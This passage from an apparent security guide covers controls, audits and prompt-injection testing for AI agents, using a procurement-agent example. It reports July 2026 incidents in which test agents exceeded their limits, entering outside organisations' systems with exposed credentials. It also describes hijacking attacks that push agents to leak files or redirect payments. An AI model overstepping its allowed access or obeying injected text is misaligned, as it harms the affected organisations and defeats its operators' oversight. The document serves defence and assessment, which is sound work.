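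An automatic halt will sometimes be a false alarm. If the agent orders office supplies, a false alarm delays orders by an hour or two. A hospital that uses an agent to order medicines might restrict the agent to read-only access instead of halting it, and have a pharmacist place the orders until someone has investigated.

### Several agents working together

In the Five Eyes scenario, other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's output, so one compromise affects all of them. The first control for a group of agents is a *registry*, a list of every authorised agent with its keys and role. The agencies recommend regularly comparing the registry with the agents that are running, and refusing access to any that aren't on it. This should expose an agent that a business team set up and forgot, provided the team's software can't bypass the systems that check the registry.

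An agent may also delegate work to another agent. ASD's ACSC recommends that delegated permissions expire and that the system record who granted what to whom. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. If the procurement agent asks a second agent to compare three quotes, the second agent needs read access to three documents for perhaps 20 minutes. It doesn't need the procurement agent's right to place orders, or permission to delegate the work again.

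The agencies' third control is to separate roles, for example into an "Orchestrator", a "Reader" and an "Actuator". In the procurement system, the orchestrator would assign the work, the reader would open suppliers' emails and tracking messages, and the actuator would submit orders and payments. An attacker who fooled the reader agent would not be able to use it to make payments.

The protection gained by separating the reader from the actuator depends on what passes between them. The test of three CaMeL agents showed that an instruction in a database could pass from one agent to the next as part of an ordinary message. The reader should therefore pass on fixed fields, such as a supplier number and an amount, and the actuator should take the bank details from the company's own records. NIST similarly recommends limiting communication between agents to intended channels.

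Groups of agents also need limits on how much work they can generate. The agencies give an example of a structural risk in which a small fault makes agents keep replanning and handing work to one another until the system runs short of resources. A cap on calls per job would stop this early, even if no one understood the fault.

### The incidents of July 2026

The Five Eyes scenario is hypothetical and involves an outside attacker. In July 2026, several organisations had real incidents in which agents went beyond their instructions without an attacker. All the incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, with some of the models' normal safeguards turned off.

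On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous agent had entered part of its production systems (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The agent had gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but had not finished checking whether the intrusion affected customers' or partners' data. It didn't yet know whose agent was responsible.

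Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent was running on two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, during an internal test. OpenAI later found that the models had also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services. Fortune (2026) reports that Modal Labs, another technology company, said it was also affected.

Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and tightened the rules on what may run on its systems. It also changed its alerting so that serious alerts reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model and restricted access to it. It also introduced stricter infrastructure controls, accepting that they would slow its research.

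Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three incidents. Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models accessed or interacted with the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner left the connection open. It found no evidence of lasting harm or stolen data, and suspended all hacking tests that might reach the public internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

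The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a similar problem on 28 July. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of one test. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour. On 1 October, AISI published an update on the security changes it had made to its tests and the work still to be done.

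These incidents are much better evidence about controls than about how often an ordinary procurement agent would misbehave. Such an agent would normally keep its safeguards, and nobody would ask it to break into anything. Anthropic's models had the wrong information about their environment, so a limit that existed only in their instructions did not stop them. A network block would have worked whatever information they had.

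### The NCSC's interim advice

The NCSC published its advice on 20 August in response to several such incidents, and said formal guidance would replace it. The advice is mainly for organisations that give agents a lot of autonomy. The NCSC recommends first deciding how much autonomy the agent needs and how much risk the organisation will accept, then choosing controls to match. It also recommends writing down "red lines" that the agent must not cross, and repeating critical instructions during long tasks, because an agent may lose them when the harness shortens its context. It says nobody should rely on prompts alone.

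The advice includes a four-level scale for network access, from unrestricted access to no outside connection and a locally hosted model. A second scale covers the separation of computing resources and ends with dedicated hardware. The procurement agent can't reach the highest level of network restriction because it has to write to suppliers. Its owner would instead aim for a short list of permitted destinations. OWASP has also introduced a maturity framework for agent security. Such scales help organisations plan improvements, but they become part of a baseline only when someone sets the level each kind of agent must reach.

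| | Five Eyes guidance | NCSC interim advice | US practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | May 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Main readers | Anyone who designs, builds, sells or runs agents | Organisations building environments for highly autonomous agents | Organisations training or testing highly capable agents |
| Tasks | Low-risk and non-sensitive only | Depends on autonomy and accepted risk | Long tasks with limited supervision |
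| Network access | Isolation, with human approval where a mistake would be costly | Blocked by default where possible | A strict list of destinations where possible, through a monitored gateway |
| Stopping the agent | Interruption during tasks, and automatic cuts in permissions | An immediate halt, including network and model connections | Ways to block, contain or terminate activity quickly |

The three documents agree on least privilege, monitoring and preparing for incidents, and none relies on the model's good behaviour alone. They differ most in the failures they anticipate. The Five Eyes scenarios mostly involve attackers or faulty designs. The other two documents pay more attention to agents that get around their own restrictions, and NIST advises organisations to expect agents to "frequently locate and exploit" weaknesses. The same permission check would still block the change of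 bank details, whether an attacker caused the request or the agent initiated it.

### Low-risk tasks only, or controls that match the risk

When the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published the Five Eyes guidance, it advised organisations to introduce agents gradually and limit them to low-risk tasks. The guidance itself states more bluntly that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Read literally, this rules out the procurement agent, and probably any email agent, since most inboxes contain something sensitive.

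A strict rule is reasonable because the agencies consider security practices, tests and standards for agents immature, and a small company is unlikely to build a policy decision point before it tries an agent. The agencies also suggest asking whether a repetitive task needs an agent, or needs doing at all. For example, ordinary software can match most invoices to orders without the risk of treating text in a supplier's email as instructions.

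But the strict rule doesn't fit well with the rest of the guidance, which recommends several levels of approval for high-stakes actions that low-risk agents would seldom take. It also doesn't match current practice. The guidance itself says that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and DRCF, a forum of UK regulators, reports that regulators are experimenting with agents that check whether companies comply with rules. These uses aren't necessarily safe, but a baseline that assumes they don't happen won't help the organisations that most need it.

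The NCSC, which helped write the Five Eyes guidance, takes the more practical approach in its August advice. The weakness of this approach is that each organisation decides how much risk to accept, and a company in a hurry can accept too much. In July, the organisations whose systems the agents entered had no say in how much risk was accepted.

The two approaches are easier to reconcile if "low-risk" describes an action and its limits rather than the whole job. Placing a £50 order with an approved supplier is low-risk if software outside the model caps the amount. Paying £48,000 to a new account is not, so a person has to decide whether to make the payment. An organisation should follow the Five Eyes advice literally unless it can enforce limits on individual actions. If it can, it has a reasonable case for giving its agents more important work, starting, as the NCSC suggests, during office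 hours, when more people are available to supervise.

### The US practices and the victims of an incident

In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the US National Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for incidents that agents cause. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) notes that the practices focus on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. NIST says they may also apply to organisations that use such agents.

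The practices concern a "control incident", in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks its operator's limits. An action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker directed it. The attack on the procurement agent would therefore be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. An agent that broke company rules by deciding on its own to pay a supplier early could cause a control incident. Staff often won't know in the first hour which kind of incident they have, so a company should use the same halt procedure for both and classify the incident later.

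The practices also cover near misses, such as an agent that tries to make a forbidden payment and fails because the supplier's account is closed. NIST recommends setting severity criteria for events, running drills, and creating a channel for outsiders to report problems.

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that NIST's playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly unfair, since two of the playbook's ten practices are to coordinate with affected parties and to share information publicly. But the practices are voluntary and written mainly for the organisations running the agents. In two of Anthropic's three incidents, the affected organisation didn't know about the access until Anthropic told it. A victim in that position depends entirely on the operator to notice the access and report it honestly.

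Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so they had to use an openly available model on their own computers. Hugging Face recommends that organisations prepare for an attack by choosing and checking such a model in advance. Running the model locally also keeps stolen credentials from leaving the organisation.

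The NCSC encourages organisations to make their agents' outgoing activity easy to identify. With a label, Hugging Face could have known several days earlier whose agent it was dealing with, although an agent that leaves by a route its owner didn't intend may not carry one. For the procurement agent, the label could simply be a line in every email with the company's name, a statement that an agent wrote the message, and a phone number for someone who can stop the agent.

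The division of responsibilities between model developers, the organisations that deploy agents, and users is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which describes a meeting of more than 400 participants, lists it as an area for future work. Until it is settled, a company that buys an agent should use the contract to require prompt notice of incidents and access to the vendor's logs.

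### A minimum for agents

These controls build on ordinary security that the organisation should already have in place. ASD's ACSC lists prerequisites including strong authentication, encryption, supplier risk management, and regular tests of the incident response plan. It also lists using only components that the organisation fully understands, which is unrealistic for AI if taken literally. Nobody fully understands a large language model, but an organisation can at least understand everything the model can reach.

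The values are illustrative. A read-only agent does not need the approval control or the control on delays and reversal. A coding agent also needs the controls in its own table.

| Control | Parameter, with an example | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Each agent has its own identity and a named owner | Owners confirm the agent's access every 3 months | No two agents share a credential, and each listed owner answers for theirs |
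| Credentials expire | 15 minutes, or the end of the job if sooner | An expired test token fails |
| Software outside the model checks every action | Orders up to £500, and £2,000 a day | An order for £501 waits, and a permission removed during a job blocks the next request |
| The agent uses only approved tools and versions | Staff review the list every 3 months | An unlisted version doesn't load |
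| The agent runs in isolation, with network access blocked by default | A list of approved destinations | A connection to an unlisted site fails |
| People approve high-stakes actions | Any change to bank details | A test change waits, and the approver sees the original document |
| Staff can delay or undo changes | New bank details wait 24 hours | Staff cancel a test change during the wait |
| Logs are beyond the agent's reach | Transcripts for 90 days, payment records for 7 years | The agent can't delete an entry, and a reviewer traces a payment to the text behind it |
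| Staff can halt the agent at any hour | 5 minutes | A timed drill stops the agent, its jobs and its queued payments |
| Outsiders can report a problem | A reply within 1 hour | A test call reaches someone who can halt the agent |

Groups of agents need three more.

| Control | Parameter, with an example | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A registry lists every authorised agent | Software compares it with running agents daily | An unregistered test agent gets no access |
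| Delegated permissions are narrower than the original and expire | 20 minutes, with no further delegation | A second agent fails to place an order or start a third |
| The agent that reads outsiders' text can't carry out payments | The fields it may pass on: supplier number, order number and amount | Its credentials fail at the payment system, and the harness rejects a message with extra text |

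## Checking that controls are in place

When a company says it logs its agents' activity, it could mean that it has a logging policy, that logging runs on every agent, or that an investigator could use the logs to find out who caused a bad payment. Each claim needs different evidence. A written policy doesn't show that anyone has switched logging on. To check that logging runs on every agent, someone has to compare the logs with a full list of agents. Even then, logging may fail against an attacker, and attack tests are needed to find that out.

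### Examining, interviewing and testing

SP 800-53A, NIST's companion volume on assessment, has procedures for checking the controls in the catalogue. NIST describes them as a starting point that organisations can tailor. The procedures use three methods, which the notes in *800-53a* set out. Assessors *examine* documents, mechanisms or activities by reviewing or observing them, *interview* people in the organisation about the control, and *test* a mechanism or activity by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing the actual result with the expected one.

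The main control for agent activity logging is AU-12, which is in all three baselines. STIGViewer's *Audit Record Generation* shows that it requires a system to generate records for the event types the organisation has selected. A company could select sign-ins and configuration changes, leave out tool calls, and satisfy AU-12 with a log that has no record of the payments an agent made. The assessor should therefore start with the list of selected events.

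Another control, AU-3, covers what each audit record contains. STIGViewer's *Content of Audit Records* lists details such as the time, the user or process involved, and whether the action succeeded. It does not list the text an agent read before acting, so the organisation has to add that requirement itself.

The table applies the three methods to the procurement agent.

| Method | What the assessor does | Evidence that counts | Evidence that doesn't |
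|---|---|---|---|
| Examine | Picks 20 real payments and looks for each one in the log | Entries that name the agent, the employee, the tool call and the permission decision | A logging policy, or a screenshot of a dashboard |
| Interview | Asks the log's owner what happens when an agent stops sending entries | A specific answer that the assessor can check, such as the ticket from the last gap | "Everything is logged" |
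| Test | Places a dummy order, attempts a forbidden one, then tries to delete both entries with the agent's credentials | Both entries reach the separate log system, and the deletions fail | The same test on a demonstration copy with different settings |

The forbidden order is there because a log of only successful actions would omit an attacker's failed attempts. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) ask auditors to confirm that logs include both successful and failed actions, and to check whether systems share a reliable time source. If the agent's server runs four minutes fast, its log may wrongly show that the agent read the attacker's message after making the payment.

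An agent's stated reasons are still only a clue. In July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that certifies agents, made the same point to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends relying instead on records of inputs, tool calls, permissions and approvals.

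Interviews are the weakest evidence that logging works, but they can help the assessor decide where to look. For example, an engineer might mention that the marketing team runs its agents on a different platform, which the logging documents don't cover.

Assessors also have to decide how thorough to be. The Art of Service's *Depth and Coverage Considerations in Tailoring* lists three levels of rigour (basic, focused and comprehensive) and treats sample size as a separate choice. For a read-only agent, reading the settings and tracing two entries may be enough. For an agent that pays suppliers, the assessor might trace 50 payments and trigger every tool.

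### SAFE-AI and the AI Controls Matrix guidelines

Assessors who are used to ordinary servers may not know what to ask about a model. *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025), written for MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, gives them interview questions and answers. It also matches known attacks on AI with controls from SP 800-53, and divides a system into four elements: the environment (such as networks and storage), the platform (the operating system and other software), the model, and the data used to train and tune it.

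The same control may need a different check in each element. For logging, an assessor might look at network connections in the environment, tool calls in the platform, prompts and answers for the model, and changes to the training files. The assessor should also add the emails and documents that an agent reads while working, which have no obvious place in this scheme, because indirect prompt injection arrives through them.

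SAFE-AI does not lead to a certificate or set a schedule. It adds advice to three of the seven steps in NIST's risk management process: preparing, selecting controls and assessing them. Kressel and colleagues consider the other four steps, including monitoring, largely unaffected. That seems doubtful for monitoring, since an agent's model may change several times a year.

The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines are for auditors of companies that build AI applications. Besides the yearly independent audit, the controls they accompany call for others after significant changes or when new risks emerge. For sandboxing, the auditor's work has five parts:

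1. Interview the engineers responsible.
2. Get an inventory of the AI tools and plugins.
3. Compare the inventory with other records, such as plugin directories and architecture diagrams.
4. Sort the tools by risk.
5. Inspect a sample.

Comparing the list with other records is probably the most valuable part, because a sample from an incomplete list can't include the tools missing from it.

Other parts of the guidelines are less demanding. Many checks only confirm that a policy exists and that someone reviews it each year. One control is about keeping sensitive data out of logs. If company policy doesn't allow the auditor to read the logs, the auditor may cite the policy and skip that step, which leaves mostly documents to check. The guidelines suggest looking at a test environment instead, if there is one.

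### STAR for AI

The Cloud Security Alliance also runs STAR, a public registry where vendors publish assessments of their security. At Level 1 of its AI programme, a vendor completes a questionnaire about the controls in the AI Controls Matrix. The Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* says this level involves no third-party audit.

The vendor can also submit its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated service that awards a badge. SecurityInfoWatch's *Cloud Security Alliance brings AI-assisted auditing to cloud computing* (2025) reports that the service uses a language model to check the quality of self-assessments. It may catch vague answers, but it doesn't inspect the vendor's systems, so a vendor with logging switched off could still earn the badge by describing its logging in convincing detail.

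Level 2 requires a third-party audit. The vendor can build on a certificate for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security management) or ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management), or on a SOC 2 report, in which an auditor examines a service company's controls. Each route also includes the scored questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) tells auditors on the ISO routes how to score an organisation's management of the matrix's controls. According to its *Submission Guide*, the auditor has to submit the result. This makes it harder for a vendor to exaggerate the result.

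The original Level 2 was less demanding. Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) describes it as an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate combined with a scored questionnaire. Vendors could answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps if they documented the gaps and gave a date for fixing them. A buyer should therefore check when and by which route a vendor was listed, and read the questionnaire answers for any gaps.

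### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 certification covers a particular agent, whereas certification to the ISO standards covers how a company manages security or AI. An auditor accredited by AIUC checks the company's controls each year, and AIUC tests the agent every quarter. Sensiba, an audit firm that sells the service, says that the auditor must review production code, configuration and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts. These checks would be much better evidence than a questionnaire.

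The standard's wording still leaves gaps. AIUC says that vendors *should* log inputs, outputs and tool calls, but only that they *may* make the logs tamper-evident. Human approval for sensitive actions is also optional. A certified agent could therefore make payments up to a cap without anyone's approval, and keep logs that an administrator could alter without leaving a trace.

The vendor also has a lot of influence over the assessment. It decides which agent to certify and chooses its own auditor, as Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Auditors compete for repeat business, so a strict auditor may lose clients.

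AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates, and sells insurance that becomes available with certification. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, it also helps applicants find and fix gaps before certification. Zeltser compares this arrangement to the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which were paid by the companies they rated.

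AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, since they would lose money if certified agents caused losses. This is a fair point, but the incentive applies only to agents that AIUC also insures and to losses that the policy covers. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and says that certificates should never replace an institution's own judgement.

*Cloud Security Alliance adds AIUC-1 to STAR Registry* (Lagonsin, 2026) lists the Alliance among AIUC-1's technical contributors, so the Alliance isn't a neutral judge of the standard either.

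| | Who assesses | What they check | How often | What the result doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE-AI | The organisation's own assessors, or ones it hires | SP 800-53 controls in four parts of the system | No schedule of its own | Whether the organisation meets an outside certifier's standard |
| AI Controls Matrix guidelines | An independent auditor | Policies, inventories and samples of records | At least yearly, and after significant changes | Whether a control works outside the sample |
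| STAR for AI, Level 1 | The vendor, with optional automated scoring | The vendor's answers | No audits | Whether the answers are true |
| STAR for AI, Level 2 | A certification body or audit firm | The management system and the matrix's controls | Usually yearly | How a particular agent behaves under attack |
| AIUC-1 | An accredited auditor, and AIUC | The company's controls and the agent's behaviour | Audits yearly, tests quarterly | Whether the vendor's other agents, or the customer's own settings, are safe |

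A buyer should ask which agent, tools and model version the assessment covered. Zeltser also recommends asking for the latest quarterly results, because the AIUC-1 certificate reflects only the annual audit.

### Coverage

*Coverage* is the share of agents, accounts or runs that a control reaches. (SP 800-53A uses the same word for the breadth of an assessment.) Low coverage can undermine a control that works well wherever it is installed.

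Suppose a company runs a permission check on 160 of its 200 agents, so the check's coverage is 80%. The check blocks 95% of the forbidden actions those 160 agents attempt. If all 200 agents attempt forbidden actions equally often, the company blocks 76% of them (0.80 × 0.95). Making the check perfect would raise that to 80%, but extending the existing check to the other 40 agents would raise it to 95%.

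An assessor who picks ten agents from the permission service's own list would miss the problem, because that list contains only connected agents, which all have the check. Ten agents picked at random from all 200 would include at least one without the check about 90% of the time.

The full list of agents therefore has to come from sources other than the permission service. The company could combine model providers' bills, accounts in its sign-in system, and records of network connections to model providers. If an agent appears in one of these sources but not in the permission service, the company should find out why.

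The percentage also depends on whether the company counts agents or actions. If the 160 covered agents each take 100 actions a day and the other 40 each take 600, the check covers 80% of agents but only 16,000 of 40,000 actions, or 40%. It makes sense to report both figures and to name the agents left out, because they may have something in common, such as a business team that built them without telling IT. A company might also leave out a whole category of activity, for example by monitoring every agent its staff use but none of the agents it is still testing.

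Coverage doesn't always have to be 100%. A company may decide an agent that only reads public web pages doesn't need the permission check, record the reason, and leave that agent out of the calculation. But a team could raise its percentage by excluding every difficult case, so the number of exclusions should appear next to it.

### When to check again

An annual assessment works reasonably well for a firewall whose rules rarely change. If an agent's model, prompt or tools change every month, a report that is nearly a year old is about eleven changes out of date. Quarterly tests reduce that to two or three. An annual audit is still useful for things that change slowly, such as who is accountable for each agent and whether anyone follows up on exceptions.

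More frequent checks have to take little effort, so software should do most of them, as CISA's tools do for office-suite settings. To check logging, a script could make each agent take a harmless, marked action every day and alert someone if the action isn't logged. Otherwise, an empty log could mean either that the agent was idle or that logging has failed.

Other checks can wait until something relevant changes. AIUC lists changes that should trigger a reassessment, and generally prefers to repeat only the affected checks if the organisation can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. The table suggests checks for each type of change, based mostly on AIUC's list of changes.

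| Change | What to check |
|---|---|
| New model or safety settings | Attack tests, and whether the log entries are still complete |
| Edited system prompt or guardrail | Who approved the edit, and attack tests on the tasks it affects |
| New tool or connected system | The agent's permissions for it, and whether its calls reach the log |
| New credentials, spending limit or approval threshold | Whether a request just over the limit fails or waits for approval |
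| Fine-tuning on internal data | Who can use the model |
| Changes to logging or the halt procedure | A dummy action and a timed drill |
| More users or a new purpose | Coverage, and whether the baseline still fits |
| An incident or near miss | The control that failed, on every agent that relies on it |

The model is checked after fine-tuning because it may now contain sensitive information. If it does, Kressel and colleagues would treat the model itself as sensitive.

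AIUC-1 also gives a 10% change in evaluation performance, in either direction, as an example of a change that needs approval. This threshold is useful, but it shouldn't be the only reason to require approval, because a new tool could give an agent access to the payroll system without changing any of its evaluation scores.

If a vendor changes its product without notice, the daily marked action would at least catch an update that stopped the logging.

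## Testing controls against attack and error

A daily marked action shows that logging works, but a team must run many trials and count the failures to estimate how often a filter misses a malicious email or an agent deletes something nobody asked it to delete.

### Building an attack test

Suppose a company wants to know whether the filter on its email agent's inbox is any good. It has to settle five things before it starts:

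- the task, such as summarising today's mail
- the attacker's goal, such as getting `contract.pdf` sent to an outside address
- what the attacker controls, here the text of one incoming email but not the user's request or the system prompt
- the defence, with its settings fixed
- the comparison, which means running the same cases with the filter off and then on

The test needs runs with the filter off, which are easy to skip, because a recent model may ignore most planted text on its own. If 2 of 100 attacks succeed without the filter and 1 of 100 with it, the company has learned almost nothing about the filter.

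Three rates summarise the results. The *attack success rate* is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. *Task success under attack* is the share of attacked cases in which the agent finishes the user's job and does nothing for the attacker. The *false alarm rate* is the share of harmless items that a control blocks or flags. The table's figures are invented.

| | Filter off | Filter on |
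|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks completed, with no attack | 90 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Attack success rate | 60 of 200 (30%) | 12 of 200 (6%) |
| Task success under attack | 110 of 200 (55%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| False alarm rate | Not applicable | 50 of 10,000 emails (0.5%) |

This filter stops four out of five attacks that would otherwise succeed. Task success under attack hardly rises, though, because a blocked email sometimes contains information the user needed. Six ordinary tasks also fail with the filter on. A buyer who saw only the attack success rate would miss both problems, since even an agent that refused every request would get the best possible score of 0%.

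### AgentDojo

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the benchmark that researchers often use to test CaMeL, follows this design closely. It simulates four settings, including an office workspace and a bank, each with its own data and tools. In the bank, for example, the user might ask the agent to pay a bill described in a file, while the attacker wants the agent to send as much money as possible to another account.

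The test inserts the attacker's text in preset places where an outsider could realistically write, such as the body of an email. When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the environment to determine whether the agent paid the bill and whether any money reached the attacker.

A second language model could judge the agent with less programming, but text that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge. Fixed checks avoid that problem but detect only what their designers thought of, so an agent that leaked the same data by an unexpected route could pass.

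Each environment pairs every user task with every attacker goal. The workspace has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 pairs, and the four environments together have 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current number above 900. The original 629 pairs contain only 27 attacker goals, so many pairs test the same goal. A model that is unusually careful with security codes will probably resist the attack in all 40 workspace pairs where the attacker wants one.

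AgentDojo also gives the agent each attacker's goal as if it were the user's own request. If the agent can't make a transfer even then, its failure to make one under attack isn't evidence that it resisted. This check mattered in 2024 because Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, while weaker models often tried to follow the planted instruction but couldn't carry it out.

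The best models of the time completed less than 66% of the ordinary tasks. Attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents in less than 25% of cases, and a separate detector reduced that to 8%. But most of the attacks were general-purpose rather than designed for a particular model or defence.

### How much depends on the attacker

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measured how much a better attack raises the success rate of agent hijacking. Its January 2025 paper *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported AgentDojo tests of an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the most resistant models. The strongest attack included in the benchmark succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, and the strongest succeeded 81% of the time.

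Both figures are for the same model, so the rise came from the attack. The testers wrote their attacks using some of the workspace tasks and measured them on others, so the attacks were probably not just tuned to particular tasks. They also worked in the other three environments.

CAISI's breakdown by goal is just as useful, because an average hides how often the most damaging attacks succeed. The average success rate was 57% across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, but the rates for individual goals varied widely. Running a malicious script had a high success rate and is among the most damaging goals, since it could let the attacker take over the computer.

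In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. Some of the defences protect against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make a model break its developer's rules. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

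Two of the defences are simple methods that many developers use: marking text to make its source clearer, and repeating the user's task after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but the adaptive attack did so more than 95% of the time. Against a model trained to resist injection, the adaptive attack raised the success rate from 2% to 96%. The most resistant of four separate detectors still let 71% of attacks succeed.

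These figures describe a very determined attacker. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and when their automated attack targeted detectors, it could see how suspicious each attempt had looked. Someone emailing a company from outside would normally get much less feedback. But participants in an online contest, who also often had little feedback, collectively broke every scenario in a selected set, compared with 69% for the automated attack.

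All 12 defences are meant to detect bad text or change how the model responds to it. None sets a fixed limit on actions, so the study is not evidence against controls such as a mail server that blocks unapproved messages.

In a later public contest, more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attack attempts against 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on every model. Resistance varied sharply between models, and more capable models weren't reliably more resistant. Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but not the other way round.

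Few companies can organise anything on that scale, but a company can start with attacks that have already beaten a resistant model, then pay a few skilled testers to spend several days attacking its own system. It should tell them exactly how the defence works. If they fail, that doesn't prove the defence is secure, but it is much better evidence than a pass against an old list of attacks.

### Figures from system cards

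Developers publish some attack results in *system cards*, which describe how they tested a model before release. The table gives figures from Anthropic's cards, taken from a VentureBeat report for Opus 4.6 and from a review by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026) for the other two.

| Model | Setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
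| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer screen, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |

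Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in the coding test, but most attacks succeeded in another setting. A company that chose the model for its coding result and then used it to operate a browser would have been badly misled. Safeguards helped when the model operated a screen, but an attacker with 200 attempts still succeeded more often than not.

The fall from 2.09% to 0.41% is a real improvement if both models faced the same test. The 0% for Opus 4.6 and the result for Opus 4.8 come from different cards, and the attacks may have become stronger in between, so the difference doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is worse.

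A buyer also needs to know whether a figure like 0.41% is the share of scenarios in which at least one of the 200 attempts worked, or the share of individual attempts that worked. If it is the share of individual attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker with 200 of them would have about a 56% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9959²⁰⁰), rather than 0.41%.

Some results are easier to compare between developers because an outside company runs the test. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, which hosted the 13-model contest. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are the same underlying model.

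Cards go out of date quickly. Anthropic released new versions in September and November 2026, and the contents list in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) shows that the November card again has a section on prompt injection in agents. Buyers should read the card for the exact model they will use, but it won't cover their own tools and permissions, so they still have to run their own test.

### Small rates and large numbers

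An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed at least once if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

Real attempts are rarely independent. An attacker who learns from each failure will do better than independent attempts would, while one who repeats the same email may keep failing for the same reason. CAISI's results for five attack goals show the second effect. When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, average success rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance, success would have been almost certain for all five goals. The 80% average suggests that the agent resisted at least some of the attacks almost every time. For instance, the average would be 80% if four attacks always succeeded within 25 tries and the fifth never did.

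By the same arithmetic, if the true success rate is 1%, a test of 300 independent attacks will find no successes about 5% of the time, so a team that sees none can't rule out a true rate of nearly 1%. As a rough rule, the highest rate still reasonably consistent with no successes is 3 divided by the number of trials. Supporting a claim of less than 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a success.

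By that rule, the 949 failed attempts against GPT-5.5 in the earlier test are consistent with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.3%. This limit applies only to attacks like the ones tested. A new attack could succeed more often, and new attacks raised the rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 11% to 81%.

A small difference between two test results may be due to chance. If 5 of 100 attacks succeed without a filter and 2 of 100 succeed with it, the filter may have had no effect. A team with these results should run several hundred more cases before paying for the filter.

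Even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when a filter checks many documents. At a rate of 0.5%, a filter that checks 200,000 documents a day will flag 1,000 harmless ones. If 20 documents that day are malicious and the filter catches 18, staff will see 1,018 alarms, of which fewer than one in 50 is real. Reviewing them at two minutes each takes 34 hours, or the full working day of more than four people. If the filter blocks documents without a review, the company loses 1,000 harmless documents a day instead.

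The team should set an acceptable failure rate before it sees the results, based on the harm a failure could cause. An agent that receives 50 malicious emails a year and falls for 1% of them will fail about once every two years. That may be fine if the worst result is a misleading summary. If the agent can make payments, that rate is acceptable only if a control outside the model, such as the procurement agent's £2,000 daily limit, caps the loss.

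### Removing a permission to see whether the agent needs it

Some useful tests need no attacker. To apply least privilege, a company must know which permissions a job needs. One way to find out is to remove a permission and check whether the job still gets done.

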